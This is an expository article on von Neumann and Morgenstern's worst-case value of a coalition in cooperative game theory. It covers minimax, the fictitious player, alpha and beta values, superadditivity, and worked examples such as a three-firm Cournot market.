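# Von Neumann and Morgenstern's value of a coalition: what a group can guarantee itself against outsiders

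## Background: coalitions, side payments and the effect of outsiders

Cooperative game theory studies what groups of players, such as people, firms, political parties or countries, can achieve through binding agreements, and how they might divide the proceeds. The field dates from 1944, when the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. According to *Games in Coalitional Form* (Kalai, 2007), the book introduced two theories, one about how players choose strategies and one about how coalitions form and share payoffs. Each possible coalition has a value, a single number that summarizes information from the first theory for use in the second. When outsiders can affect what a coalition earns, computing its value requires an assumption about how they will behave.

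### Games, equilibrium and zero-sum games

A game in strategic form consists of a set of players N = {1, …, n} and, for each player, a set of strategies and a payoff function. A strategy is a complete plan for playing the game. The payoff function uᵢ gives player i's payoff for every combination of the players' strategies, so what one player gets generally depends on what all the others do. Players may also choose among their strategies at random (a "mixed" strategy), and the payoff is then an average.

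The standard prediction for players who act separately comes from Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies s in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone:

uᵢ(s) ≥ uᵢ(tᵢ, s₋ᵢ) for every player i and every strategy tᵢ,

where s₋ᵢ stands for the strategies of everyone except i. Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one such equilibrium, provided that players may randomise.

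An equilibrium can leave every player worse off than another outcome would. In one of Nash's examples, two players have two strategies each. If both choose their first strategy, each earns 1; if both choose their second, each loses 1. If they choose differently, the player who chose the second strategy earns 10 and the other loses 10. A player does better with the second strategy whatever the other does (earning 10 instead of 1, or losing 1 instead of 10), so in the only equilibrium both choose it and lose 1. Both would prefer the outcome where they play their first strategies, but neither can rely on a promise to do so if the other can break it.

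In a zero-sum game the payoffs always add up to zero. With two players, one player's gain is the other's loss, so hurting the opponent is the same as helping oneself. Suppose two people each show heads or tails, and the first wins a dollar from the second if the coins match and pays a dollar if they do not. The first player can guarantee an average of zero by tossing the coin, and the second can keep the first from averaging more than zero by doing the same. Von Neumann showed in 1928 that every finite two-person zero-sum game has such a value, an amount that one player can guarantee and the other can prevent the first from exceeding. Most economic situations are not zero-sum, since a price war, for example, can hurt every firm in it.

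### Coalitions and side payments

In cooperative theory, players can commit themselves. Nash describes a cooperative game as having the usual players, strategies and payoffs, but also letting players communicate and form coalitions "enforced by an umpire". In practice the umpire might be a court that upholds contracts. In the two-player example above, an enforceable agreement to each play their first strategy turns a joint loss of 2 into a joint gain of 2.

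A coalition S is any group of players that acts as one under a binding agreement. A single player counts as a coalition, and the coalition of all players, N, is called the grand coalition. The outsiders are the players not in S, written N∖S. Three players can form seven coalitions: three singles, three pairs and the grand coalition.

Members of a coalition often need to compensate one another, because a plan that maximises their joint earnings may require one member to give something up. Side payments, which are transfers of payoff between players, allow a coalition to divide its total in any way it likes. Von Neumann and Morgenstern made this possible by assuming that every participant pursues money, which they took to be divisible, "freely transferable" and identical with whatever satisfaction each participant wants.

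Kaneko and Wooders, in *Utility Theories in Cooperative Games*, distinguish two conditions within that assumption. The rules must allow transfers, and each player's utility must equal the utility of the outcome plus the amount of money received, so that an extra dollar is worth the same however rich or poor the player is. The second condition is a reasonable approximation when the transfers are small relative to the players' incomes. It does not require comparing one person's happiness with another's.

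Their voting example shows how side payments change the possible results. Three voters choose between two policies by majority. The first policy is worth 10 to voter 1, 10 to voter 2 and nothing to voter 3; the second is worth 15 to voter 3 and nothing to the others. Without side payments, only two results are possible, (10, 10, 0) and (0, 0, 15). With them, voters 1 and 2 could adopt the first policy and each give 5 to voter 3, which yields (5, 5, 10), or divide the 20 in any other way. Nash considered it "unnecessarily restrictive" to assume transferability from outside the game, since one can include any transfers that are really possible in the game as strategies. The assumption nevertheless simplifies the analysis greatly, because the total is then all one needs to know about what a coalition can achieve. Most of the literature discussed below uses this assumption, which is called "transferable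 utility".

### The characteristic function, the core and the Shapley value

The characteristic function v assigns each coalition S a number v(S), called its value. By convention, the empty set has value zero.

In an example from Kalai, three municipalities, here called East, West and South, need water purification plants. Separate plants would cost East $20 million, West $30 million and South $50 million. A joint plant would cost $40 million for East and West, $60 million for East and South, and $80 million for either West and South or all three. A coalition's value is what its members save by building together. In millions of dollars, East and West save 20 + 30 − 40 = 10, East and South also save 10, West and South save nothing, and all three together save 100 − 80 = 20. A municipality on its own saves nothing.

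Theorists usually assume that a characteristic function is superadditive, which means that two coalitions with no member in common are worth at least as much together as apart:

v(S ∪ T) ≥ v(S) + v(T).

The usual justification is that a merged coalition could always let its two parts act as they did before. Ray, in *Lecture Notes on Binding Agreements*, calls this a good assumption in many cases, but not all. When it holds, no arrangement yields more in total than the grand coalition, and the remaining question is how to divide v(N).

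One answer is the core. Let xᵢ be the amount that player i receives and x(S) the sum of these amounts over the members of S. A division x belongs to the core if

x(N) = v(N), and x(S) ≥ v(S) for every coalition S.

A division is in the core if it distributes the full amount and no coalition could do better by leaving. For the municipalities, the core contains every division of the 20 in which nobody receives a negative amount and neither West nor South receives more than 10. If West took 12, East and South would share only 8, but they could save 10 by building without West.

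The core may also be empty. Ray takes three players and supposes that each is worth nothing alone, any pair is worth *a*, and all three together are worth *b*. A division in the core must give each pair at least *a*. Adding the three conditions counts every player's share twice, so 2*b* ≥ 3*a*, and the core is empty whenever *b* < 3*a*/2. This happens when three people divide a dollar by majority vote, because any two of them can take the whole dollar, which makes *a* and *b* both equal to one dollar. In any division, some pair receives less than a dollar and can outvote the third player to get more.

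The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, always picks exactly one division. Player i receives

φᵢ(v) = Σ [(|S| − 1)! (n − |S|)! / n!] × [v(S) − v(S∖{i})],

where the sum runs over all coalitions S that contain i, and |S| is the number of members of S. The last bracket is what i adds to the coalition. The weights correspond to a simple story: the players arrive one at a time in random order, each collects what his or her arrival adds to the value of those already present, and the Shapley value is the average over all orders. East adds nothing if it arrives first, 10 if it arrives second and 20 if it arrives last, for an average of 10. West and South average 5 each. East thus ends up paying 10 of the 80 million, West 25 and South 45.

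Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, treats the core mainly as a prediction of what players will agree to when they can regroup freely, and the Shapley value mainly as a recommendation that players who contribute more receive more. Both are calculated from a given function v, so a mistaken or arbitrary v(S) affects both which agreements are judged stable and what share each player receives.

### Why outsiders matter

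In the municipal example, the cost of a plant for East and West does not depend on what South builds. The value of a coalition S, written v(S), is then the largest total its members can achieve with a joint plan. Serrano points out that the standard model assumes outsiders cannot prevent a coalition from reaching the payoffs assigned to it.

An externality is an effect of outsiders' actions, or of how outsiders are grouped, on a coalition's payoff. For example, *Sewage Discharging in a Line* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) studies firms along a river with a legal limit on pollution at each outlet. How much a downstream firm may discharge depends on how much pollution arrives from upstream, so a downstream coalition's profit depends partly on upstream firms outside it.

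A coalition's total payoff depends on its members' joint strategy and on the outsiders' strategies. The coalition can choose its joint strategy to maximise the payoff, but the maximum still varies with what the outsiders do, and the characteristic function needs a single number. *Optimistic and pessimistic approaches for cooperative games* (2024) states that the value depends on assumptions about how the agents outside the coalition behave. Ray notes that there are "several options" for turning a strategic game into a characteristic function, and different options can give the same coalition different values.

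A coalition's worth can also depend on how outsiders group themselves, since two outsiders who coordinate may act differently from two who compete. The economist Parkash Chander observes that a characteristic function cannot represent this because it has only one entry for each coalition. The Shapley value in its original form has the same limitation, since it assumes that a coalition's worth does not depend on how the outside players organise themselves (*Balanced contributions, consistency, and value for games with externalities*, 2025).

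In 1963 Robert Thrall and William Lucas proposed a richer description, the partition function. A partition P divides all the players into separate coalitions, and the partition function gives a value v(S, P) to each coalition S within each partition P that contains it. In the definition used by *The Shapley Axiomatization for Values in Partition Function Games* (2013), a game has externalities if some coalition has different values in two partitions. The partition function lets a coalition's value depend on how outsiders are grouped, but it does not specify which grouping the coalition should expect or what the groups will do to one another. Ray and Vohra (1997), in *Equilibrium Binding Agreements*, therefore start from the strategic form and model the outsiders' behaviour explicitly.

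### The three-firm market

In a simple example, three firms, A, B and C, sell the same product and have no costs. Each chooses an output between 0 and 12 units, and fractions are allowed. The price is 12 minus the total output, but never falls below zero. If the firms make Q units altogether and Q is no more than 12, a firm that makes q of them earns q × (12 − Q). This is a Cournot oligopoly, a market in which firms choose quantities and the total determines the price. Each extra unit from one firm imposes an externality on the other two by lowering the price they receive.

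Suppose first that the firms act separately. If the other two make R units between them, a firm that makes q units earns q × (12 − R − q), which is largest at q = (12 − R)/2. When all three firms follow this rule and make the same output, R = 2q, so q = (12 − 2q)/2 and q = 3. Total output is 9, the price is 3, and each firm earns 9, for a total of 27. This is the only Nash equilibrium with a positive price. In the others, every pair of firms makes at least 12 units, so the price is zero and no firm can earn anything by changing its own output. From here on, "the equilibrium" means the one in which each firm makes 3 units.

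Now suppose that all three sign a binding agreement to act together. Their joint earnings are Q × (12 − Q), which is largest at Q = 6. The price is then 6 and the total is 36. Cutting output from 9 units to 6 raises their total earnings by 9, and side payments let them split the 36 as they please. The value of the grand coalition is unambiguously v(N) = 36, because it has no outsiders.

The value of a two-firm coalition depends on what the third firm does. An agreement between A and B does not bind C. If A and B make 6 units between them, they earn 36 if C makes nothing, 18 if C makes 3 units, and nothing if C makes 6 or more. They could choose another output, but their earnings would still depend on C. The problem is slightly worse for a single firm, because the two outsiders might act separately or together.

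The value of v({A, B}) affects the agreement among all three firms. A core division must give A and B together at least v({A, B}), so C can receive at most 36 − v({A, B}). The more A and B could earn without C, the less C can demand, and the same applies to each of the other firms.

The literature makes three kinds of assumption about how outsiders respond to a coalition. The first, Von Neumann and Morgenstern's, is that outsiders do their worst, so a coalition is worth the most it can guarantee itself whatever they do. The second is that outsiders carry on as before. This is close to the "myopic expectations" in *Coalitional stability under myopic expectations and externalities* (Bonifacio, Fonseca-Mairena and Neme, 2025), where players judge a move by its immediate outcome and expect no further reaction. The third is that outsiders pursue their own interest, as in the definition that Liu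 and colleagues take from Chander and Tulkens (1997), in which each outsider separately chooses whatever is best for itself.

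## Von Neumann and Morgenstern's construction

The worst-case assumption comes from von Neumann's theorem about two-player zero-sum games, where it needs little justification because each player profits from the other's losses. Von Neumann and Morgenstern extended this reasoning to larger games, first by treating a coalition and its outsiders as the two opponents in a zero-sum game. They then showed how to convert any other game into a zero-sum one, but this step required them to justify the assumption that outsiders would be hostile.

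### The minimax theorem of 1928

Von Neumann presented his first work on games at Göttingen in December 1926 and published it in 1928. Kjeldsen (2001) follows its argument step by step in *John von Neumann's Conception of the Minimax Theorem*. Von Neumann began by asking how one player, in a game with any number of players, must play to get the best possible result. Each player's result depends on everyone's choices, but each player controls only their own. He could not answer the question in general, so he turned to two-player games whose payoffs add up to zero.

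Let player 1 choose a plan p and player 2 a plan r, neither knowing what the other has chosen. Player 2 then pays player 1 the amount g(p, r), which may be negative. Once player 1 has settled on p, the worst possible result is the smallest value of g(p, r) over all the plans r. By choosing the p for which this worst result is best, player 1 can be sure of getting at least

maxₚ minᵣ g(p, r).

By the same reasoning, player 2 can be sure of paying no more than

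minᵣ maxₚ g(p, r).

The first number may be smaller than the second but can never exceed it, because player 1 cannot guarantee an amount that player 2 can prevent. Forgó (2004), in *John von Neumann's Contribution to Modern Game Theory*, illustrates the gap with a penalty kick in football. The entries below are invented but plausible averages of goals scored in ten attempts.

| Kicker aims | Keeper moves right | Keeper stays in the middle | Keeper moves left |
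|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 5 | 8 | 9 |
| Middle | 8 | 3 | 8 |
| Left | 9 | 8 | 5 |

A kicker who always aims at the same side can be sure of only 5 goals, since the keeper may learn to expect it. A keeper who always stays in the middle can be sure of conceding no more than 8. These guarantees leave the result undetermined between 5 and 8. Both players can do better by choosing at random. If the kicker aims right five times in twelve, left five times in twelve and at the middle twice in twelve, the average is about 7.17 goals whatever the keeper does. The keeper can hold the average to the same 7.17 by using the same proportions, so the two guarantees are now equal.

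Von Neumann proved that this always works. In every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many strategies, if the players may randomise, then

maxₚ minᵣ g(p, r) = minᵣ maxₚ g(p, r) = M,

where g now stands for the average payment. The number M is the value of the game to player 1, and −M is its value to player 2. A player 1 who uses an optimal plan gets at least M on average against every plan of player 2, including a foolish one. Any plan that is not optimal leaves player 1 open to some reply that brings the average below M.

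Kjeldsen mentions the criticism that this way of playing is too defensive, since it offers only the best result in the worst case. Another plan might well earn more against a clumsy opponent. Still, player 1 has good reason to plan for the worst here, because player 2 profits from bringing it about.

Accounts of von Neumann's 1928 proof differ. Forgó writes that it used a fixed-point theorem (a result showing that a function maps some point to itself). Kjeldsen went through the 1928 text and found no mention of fixed points. According to Kjeldsen, von Neumann first made that connection in a 1937 paper on economic growth, and the 1944 book contains a completely different proof. Kjeldsen's account seems safer because it works line by line from the original text.

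### A coalition against everyone else

With three or more players, the theorem no longer applies directly. Player 1's losses may go to player 2 or player 3, so he has no single opponent whose interests are exactly opposed to his. Players 2 and 3 may also have reasons to work together.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern restored the two-sided contest by grouping the players. Take a zero-sum game with n players and any coalition S. Its members sign a binding agreement and choose a joint plan p, which specifies a strategy for each of them. The outsiders do the same and choose a joint plan r. Let U(p, r) be the total payoff of the members of S. Because all the payoffs add up to zero, the outsiders' total must be −U(p, r). The two groups are therefore playing a two-player zero-sum game, and the 1928 theorem gives it a value. That value is v(S):

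v(S) = maxₚ minᵣ U(p, r) = minᵣ maxₚ U(p, r),

where either group may randomise over its joint plans. Carpente, Casas-Méndez and colleagues (2003), in *Values for Strategic Games in Which Players Cooperate*, describe the result as the benefits that a coalition can secure for its members, independently of what the other players do.

This step relies on side payments, without which the members of S might disagree about which joint plan was best.

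The construction also assumes that the outsiders unite. In *Implementations of Cooperative Games Under Non-Cooperative Solution Concepts*, Chan (2024) writes that von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed any coalition would give rise to its complement, the coalition of all the remaining players. This assumption makes the guarantee cautious, because united outsiders can do anything they could do separately. Any amount that S can secure against all of them together is therefore also secure if they split into smaller groups.

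Several properties of v follow almost at once. The empty coalition has no members to receive or pay anything, so v(∅) = 0. The grand coalition has no outsiders, and its total payoff is zero whatever its members do, so v(N) = 0. To find the value of the outsiders, exchange the roles of the two groups. The outsiders choose r to make −U(p, r) as large as possible, while S chooses p to make it as small as possible:

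v(N∖S) = maxᵣ minₚ [−U(p, r)] = −minᵣ maxₚ U(p, r) = −v(S).

A coalition can therefore guarantee itself exactly the amount that its outsiders cannot avoid losing. This equality relies on the minimax theorem. If the players in the penalty example could not randomise, the kicker could guarantee 5 and the keeper −8, and these would not sum to zero.

The function v is also superadditive. Conversely, von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that if a function v is superadditive, assigns zero to the empty coalition and satisfies v(N∖S) = −v(S), then one can construct a zero-sum game with v as its characteristic function. Any other general property of the characteristic functions of zero-sum games therefore follows from these three.

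### The three-player majority game

The book introduces coalitions with a three-player game. Each player names one of the other two without knowing whom the others are naming. If two players name each other, they form a couple and receive half a unit each, while the third player loses one unit. Otherwise, nobody wins or loses anything.

Consider players 1 and 2 as a coalition. If they agree to name each other, they receive 1 between them, and nothing that player 3 does can change this. No other plan could bring them more, so v({1, 2}) = 1. Now consider player 3 alone. The worst case is that players 1 and 2 name each other, which costs player 3 one unit whichever name he gives, so v({3}) = −1. The rules treat all three players alike, and the complete characteristic function is therefore:

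- v(∅) = 0
- v({1}) = v({2}) = v({3}) = −1
- v({1, 2}) = v({1, 3}) = v({2, 3}) = 1
- v({1, 2, 3}) = 0

The value of each pair is minus the value of the player it leaves out, as the general rule requires.

Skill in choosing a name does not help a player in this game. A player with no information about the others has no reason to prefer one name to the other, so everything depends on whether he has reached an understanding with another player beforehand. The rules do not provide for such an understanding, so the players must reach it outside the game and be able to rely on it. This is why the theory has to consider coalitions.

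A value of −1 is what a single player can guarantee without a partner. It is not the result each player should expect, because two of the three will form a couple and win. Each member of a couple receives half a unit, and the difference between this and −1 measures how much a partner is worth.

A small change to the rules shows why v needs to contain only totals. Suppose that when players 1 and 2 form a couple, player 1 receives 0.6 and player 2 receives 0.4, while the other couples still split their unit equally. Player 1 would rather join player 2 than player 3, but player 2 can get 0.5 with player 3 and will refuse unless player 1 hands over at least 0.1. A payment of 0.1 makes the split equal again. The couple's total is still 1, so the characteristic function and the bargaining are the same as before. Von Neumann and Morgenstern discuss unequal distributions of this kind under the heading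 "Necessity of compensations".

In the majority game, outsiders who minimize a coalition's payoff also maximize their own. When players 1 and 2 combine against player 3, for example, they gain the one unit he loses. Minimizing the coalition's payoff has this effect in every zero-sum game, but no longer does when the total can change.

### The fictitious player

The three-firm market has no fixed total. If A and B lose 18, C does not necessarily gain 18, so the 1928 theorem does not directly apply to A and B against C.

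Von Neumann and Morgenstern remedied this by adding a fictitious player, here called F, who has no moves and receives minus the total of everyone else's payoffs. F's payoff is −27 when the three firms earn 27 in total and −36 when they earn 36. The four players' payoffs now always add up to zero, so the earlier definition gives every coalition in the enlarged game a value.

Consider what this means for a coalition S of real players. Its opponents are now the real outsiders together with F. As before, let U(p, r) be the total payoff of S, and let W(p, r) be the total payoff of the real outsiders. F receives −U(p, r) − W(p, r). Adding the real outsiders' payoff to F's gives

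W(p, r) + [−U(p, r) − W(p, r)] = −U(p, r).

The term W has cancelled. Whatever the real outsiders earn, F loses the same amount, so their earnings make no difference to the total of the opposing side. All that matters to that side is that S should receive as little as possible. Since F has no moves, the real outsiders carry out this aim on their own, and the value of S is again

v(S) = maxₚ minᵣ U(p, r).

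This is the maximin of S's total payoff, the largest amount its members can guarantee whatever the outsiders do. If the original game was zero-sum, F always receives zero and the values are the same as before.

The three-firm market shows the effect of this cancellation. Suppose that A and B make 6 units between them. If C makes 3 units, the price is 3, so A and B earn 18, C earns 9 and F receives −27. C and F together have −18. If C makes 12 units instead, the price falls to zero and everyone receives nothing. C has given up 9, but C and F together have improved from −18 to 0. Flooding the market is therefore best for C and F together, although it is bad for C alone. The assumption that outsiders do their worst enters the theory here, because any profit C makes is offset by an equal loss to F, so the two together gain only when A and B earn less.

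The enlarged game has twice as many coalitions as the original, because each original coalition can occur with or without F. Von Neumann and Morgenstern called the function that covers all of them the extended characteristic function. The restricted characteristic function covers only the coalitions of real players, and it is the one the rest of the theory needs.

Nash's two-player example is small enough to let us list both functions. Both players earn 1 if they choose their first strategies and lose 1 if they choose their second. A single player can guarantee himself −1 by choosing his second strategy, whereas he could lose 10 by choosing his first. Together, the players can earn 2. The values of the coalitions with F follow from the rule that a coalition's value is the negative of the value of the opposing side.

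| Coalition of real players | Value | The same coalition with F | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | F alone | −2 |
| Player 1 | −1 | Player 1 and F | 1 |
| Player 2 | −1 | Player 2 and F | 1 |
| Players 1 and 2 | 2 | Players 1, 2 and F | 0 |

The left half of the table is the restricted function, and the whole table is the extended function. The restricted function is still superadditive, but a coalition's value is no longer the negative of the real outsiders' value. The two single players can guarantee themselves −1 each, or −2 in total, while an agreement between them brings 2. They bargain over the surplus of 4.

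F must stay out of this bargaining. Suppose the players have agreed on their first strategies, so that they earn 1 each and F receives −2. If F were a real person with money, F and player 1 could do better together. Player 1 would switch to the second strategy. Even if player 2 then switched too, player 1 would have −1 and F would have 2, and F could pay player 1 a bribe of 2.5. Player 1 would end up with 1.5 instead of 1, and F with −0.5 instead of −2. A real person could make this offer, but F is fictitious and cannot. Chan notes that the fictitious player could not affect how the game was played but could affect the cooperative outcome by compensating players for their cooperation. Von Neumann and Morgenstern devoted several sections of their chapter on general games to limiting F's role before they settled on a definition of a solution for the real players.

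According to Chan, neither form of the function was used much for analysis. But in 1960 Robert Aumann and Bezalel Peleg worked with guarantees of the same kind in general games, without a fictitious player, and later authors called the resulting function the alpha-characteristic function. With side payments, its value for a coalition is the largest total that the members can secure whatever the others do, which is the same value the restricted function gives.

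### How the authors justified it

Von Neumann and Morgenstern discuss their assumption that the outsiders want to harm S in a section entitled "The desire to make a gain vs. that to inflict a loss". Ray quotes the central passages from pages 540 and 541, where they concede that this desire is "by no means obvious". They write that the outsiders should naturally want to increase their own expected payoff, and that this is the same as reducing the payoff of S only in a zero-sum game.

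Their first answer is that threatening harm can be useful. Causing a loss may bring the outsiders no direct profit, but it is "the way to put pressure" on an adversary, who may then pay compensation or change strategy in a way that suits the outsiders. On this reading, v(S) is a reference point for negotiations. Even if C never floods the market, A and B take into account that it could when they decide how much of the 36 to offer C for joining them.

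The argument about threats explains why someone might be interested in the worst case, and von Neumann and Morgenstern did not claim more for it. They wrote that it is "not a justification of our procedure" and only prepares the ground for one. The real justification, in their words, "consists of success in examples". Ray comments that they were fully aware of the problem, unlike many of their successors.

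The appeal to examples agrees with the standard von Neumann and Morgenstern set for economic theory in the book's first chapter. There they argue that a new theory should begin with elementary problems whose answers nobody doubts, where applications serve to corroborate the theory. It should then move on to more complicated cases, and finally to genuine prediction. One of the known results they thought worth deriving again from an exact theory was the "indeterminateness of bilateral monopoly", the fact that the price is not fully determined when a single seller faces a single buyer.

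Von Neumann and Morgenstern tested the procedure on a market with two participants. One passage in that discussion is titled "Justification of the standpoint of 58", which refers to their section on interpreting the characteristic function. A numerical example shows why such a market suited them. Suppose that a house is worth 100 to its owner and 150 to the only interested buyer, in thousands of dollars. The owner can keep the house, so v(owner) = 100. The buyer can keep his money, so v(buyer) = 0, measured from what he has at the start. If they trade, the house goes to the person who values it more, and v(both) = 150. The trade creates a gain of 50, and any price from 100 to 150 leaves both of them at least as well off as they would be without a sale. This is the familiar answer for such a market, which also leaves the exact price within that range undetermined.

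These values make sense even if nobody is vindictive. The worst the buyer can do to the owner is refuse to buy, which is also what happens if they fail to agree. The same is true of any market where each side owns its goods and can do no more than decline to trade. In the three-firm market, the worst case differs from what would ordinarily happen without an agreement, because C can hurt A and B only by giving up some of its own profit.

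### What the value was for

Von Neumann and Morgenstern needed a number for every coalition because their solution, the stable set, compares divisions by what coalitions can enforce. They consider only divisions that distribute v(N) in full and give each player i at least v({i}). One division dominates another if every member of some coalition S receives more under it and S can enforce it, meaning that the members' shares add up to no more than v(S). A collection of divisions is a stable set if no division in it dominates another in it and every division outside it is dominated by at least one inside.

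In the majority game, the three divisions (½, ½, −1), (½, −1, ½) and (−1, ½, ½) form such a set. Moving from one of them to another never benefits both members of a pair, because the player who belongs to both couples gets ½ each time. Any other division gives at least two players less than ½, and those two can form a couple and take ½ each. The solution is a list of possible couples with an equal split inside each, and the theory does not predict which couple will form. Aumann, in *von Neumann-Morgenstern Solution*, calls this the first solution concept studied and traces it to the 1928 paper. Nisan (2021) recalls in *What is a VNM stable set, really?* that William Lucas showed that some games have no stable set.

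## Computing the guarantee and its mathematical properties

In Von Neumann and Morgenstern's construction, finding a coalition's value is an optimisation problem. Outside their setting, the value can depend on whether the coalition or the outsiders commit to a strategy first.

### Who commits first

As before, let p be a joint plan of coalition S, r a joint plan of the outsiders, and U(p, r) the total payoff of S. The worst-case value, also known as the alpha value, is

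vα(S) = maxₚ minᵣ U(p, r).

Here the coalition commits to a plan, and the outsiders see it and choose the reply that leaves the coalition with the least. The coalition picks its plan with this reply in mind. Reversing the order gives the beta value:

vβ(S) = minᵣ maxₚ U(p, r).

Now the outsiders commit first and the coalition makes its best reply, so the outsiders choose the plan against which that reply earns the least. In the game itself, all players may choose at the same time. The imagined order of moves is only a way to compute the most that S can guarantee itself and the lowest total to which the outsiders can hold it. Chakrabarti, Gilles and Mallozzi (2024), in *A Generalised λ-Core Concept for Normal Form Games*, trace both formulas to work Aumann published in 1959.

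The beta value is never below the alpha value, since a coalition that knows what it is up against can do at least as well as one that does not. Apt (2010), in *Deriving cooperative games from non-cooperative ones*, proves this in one line. For any plans p′ and r′,

minᵣ U(p′, r) ≤ U(p′, r′) ≤ maxₚ U(p, r′).

The left side is the payoff that p′ guarantees to S, and the right side is the upper limit on S's payoff when the outsiders play r′, so S's largest guarantee cannot exceed the lowest such limit.

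The two values can be far apart. In the example below, the coalition and the outsiders each have two joint plans, and each entry in the matrix, taken from Carpente and colleagues, is the coalition's total payoff.

| Coalition's plan | Outsiders choose Left | Outsiders choose Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 5 | 0 |
| Bottom | 1 | 4 |

Suppose first that nobody can randomise. If the coalition commits to Top, the outsiders reply with Right and it gets 0. If it commits to Bottom, they reply with Left and it gets 1. The alpha value, or lower value of the matrix, is therefore 1. If the outsiders have to commit first, the coalition can get 5 against Left and 4 against Right, so they choose Right and the beta value, or upper value, is 4. Carpente, Casas-Méndez and colleagues (2005), in *Interval values for strategic games in which players cooperate*, suggest describing the coalition's worth as the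 interval between the two values, here from 1 to 4.

Randomising closes the gap, as it did in the penalty example. If the coalition plays Top with probability 3/8 and Bottom with probability 5/8, it averages (3/8) × 5 + (5/8) × 1 = 2.5 against Left and (5/8) × 4 = 2.5 against Right. If the outsiders choose Left and Right with equal probability, the coalition averages 2.5 whether it plays Top or Bottom. The coalition can therefore guarantee an average of 2.5, and the outsiders can prevent it from averaging more, so both values are 2.5.

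The order of moves no longer matters because whoever commits first now reveals only the probabilities. If the outsiders could see which plan the coalition had drawn before choosing their reply, randomising would not help, and the coalition could still guarantee only 1.

Each side must also be able to randomise jointly, with all its members acting on the same coin toss. Suppose that player 1 chooses Top or Bottom and two outsiders each choose Left or Right. Player 1 earns 1, except that Top earns 0 if both outsiders choose Left and Bottom earns 0 if both choose Right. Player 1 can guarantee an average of 1/2 by tossing a coin. Outsiders who share a coin can hold him to 1/2 by both choosing Left on heads and both choosing Right on tails. If they toss separate coins, they choose different sides half the time and player 1 can average 3/4, which is the lowest average they can hold him to by randomising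 independently.

If the coalition and the outsiders can each randomise jointly, and coalition members can make side payments to each other, the minimax theorem applies, so the alpha and beta values are always equal. Carpente and colleagues call it "a very strong assumption" that coalitions can randomise over their coordinated plans.

### Coalitions without side payments

Without side payments, a single total no longer describes what a coalition can achieve. Aumann and Peleg (1960), in *Von Neumann-Morgenstern solutions to cooperative games without side payments*, instead asked which lists of individual payoffs a coalition can reach. According to Peters and Sudhölter (2012), in *Bezalel Peleg*, the 1960 paper explicitly formulated alpha-effectiveness, which describes what a coalition can attain by itself, and beta-effectiveness, which describes what outsiders cannot prevent it from attaining.

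Aumann's 1961 paper *The Core of a Cooperative Game Without Side Payments* gives the full definitions. A coalition is alpha-effective for a list of payoffs if it has one plan, possibly random, that gives every member at least the listed amount whatever the outsiders do. It is beta-effective if, for every plan of the outsiders, it has a reply that gives every member at least the listed amount. The reply may depend on the outsiders' plan.

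The same paper gives a small example in which the notions differ even when everyone may randomise. Players 1 and 2 form a coalition with two joint plans, and player 3 is the only outsider. Each cell gives the payoffs of players 1 and 2.

| Coalition's plan | Player 3 chooses Left | Player 3 chooses Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |

The coalition has no single plan that ensures neither member loses on average. Suppose it plays Top with probability p. If player 3 chooses Left, player 2 averages −p, so p would have to be 0. If player 3 chooses Right, player 1 averages −(1 − p), so p would have to be 1. Since p cannot be both, the coalition is not alpha-effective for (0, 0). But if player 3 has to commit first, to Left with probability q, the coalition can reply by playing Top with probability 1 − q. The outcomes (1, −1) and (−1, 1) then each have probability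 q(1 − q), so both members average zero and the coalition is beta-effective for (0, 0).

With side payments the difference disappears, because the members' total is zero in every cell and the one who gains can always compensate the one who loses. The alpha and beta values are then both 0. The minimax theorem applies to a single payoff, but without side payments the coalition has two payoffs to protect. The problem does not arise in two-player games, where the only coalition that faces an outsider is a single player.

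Aumann found alpha-effectiveness more straightforward but thought beta-effectiveness might prove more significant because of its role in games that the same players repeat forever. In those games, the payoffs that survive deviations by every coalition are exactly those in the core based on beta-effectiveness.

### Superadditivity

The alpha value is superadditive. Gromova, Marova and Gromov (2019) prove this through a chain of inequalities in *A substitute for the classical Neumann–Morgenstern characteristic function in cooperative differential games*. Their proof amounts to the following argument for two coalitions S and T with no members in common.

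1. Let p be a plan with which S guarantees itself vα(S), and let q be a plan with which T guarantees itself vα(T).
2. The merged coalition can use p and q together, because no player belongs to both S and T.
3. Let the remaining players do anything at all, and call their plan r. From the point of view of S, the combination of q and r is just one of the many things that its outsiders might do. S therefore still gets at least vα(S).
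4. In the same way, T gets at least vα(T) against the combination of p and r.
5. The merged coalition therefore gets at least vα(S) + vα(T) whatever r is. Its best plan can only do better, so vα(S ∪ T) ≥ vα(S) + vα(T).

The proof works with or without randomising. It depends on step 3, where S has a plan that guarantees its value whatever outsiders do, including T.

S has no such plan under the beta value, because its best reply depends on what the others have done, and the others include T. Apt shows that superadditivity can therefore fail when players cannot randomise. Suppose two players each choose one of two options. Player 1 earns 1 if the choices match, player 2 earns 1 if they differ, and the other player earns nothing. Either player can earn 1 after seeing the other's choice, so vβ({1}) = vβ({2}) = 1. Together they always earn 1 in total, so vβ({1, 2}) = 1, which is less than vβ({1})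 + vβ({2}) = 2. Superadditivity fails here because each player's beta value assumes that player moves last, and they cannot both move last in the same game.

This example contradicts the claim in the 2005 paper by Carpente and colleagues that the beta value without randomising is always superadditive. The last step of their proof replaces a maximum of minima with a minimum of maxima, which may be larger. With joint randomising and side payments, the beta value equals the alpha value, so it is superadditive. In Apt's game each player is then worth 1/2. Aumann proved the corresponding property for beta-effectiveness without side payments, using a fixed-point theorem to find plans for S and T that are good replies to each other.

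Conversely, every superadditive function w is the alpha value of some game, so superadditivity is the only restriction that the worst-case definition places on v. Carpente and colleagues recall von Neumann and Morgenstern's construction of such a game, in which each player names a coalition that he wants to join. If all the members of a coalition S name exactly S, it forms and they share w(S) equally. Any player left over receives the value that w assigns to him alone. The members of S can secure w(S) by all naming S, and they cannot get more if each outsider names only himself, because w is superadditive.

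### The three-firm market

In the three-firm market, C can make 12 units by itself. This drives the price to zero whatever A and B produce, so they earn nothing under any plan. They cannot do worse than that because they have no costs. A single firm faces two outsiders, either of which can flood the market alone. The worst-case values are therefore:

- v({A}) = v({B}) = v({C}) = 0
- v({A, B}) = v({A, C}) = v({B, C}) = 0
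- v({A, B, C}) = 36

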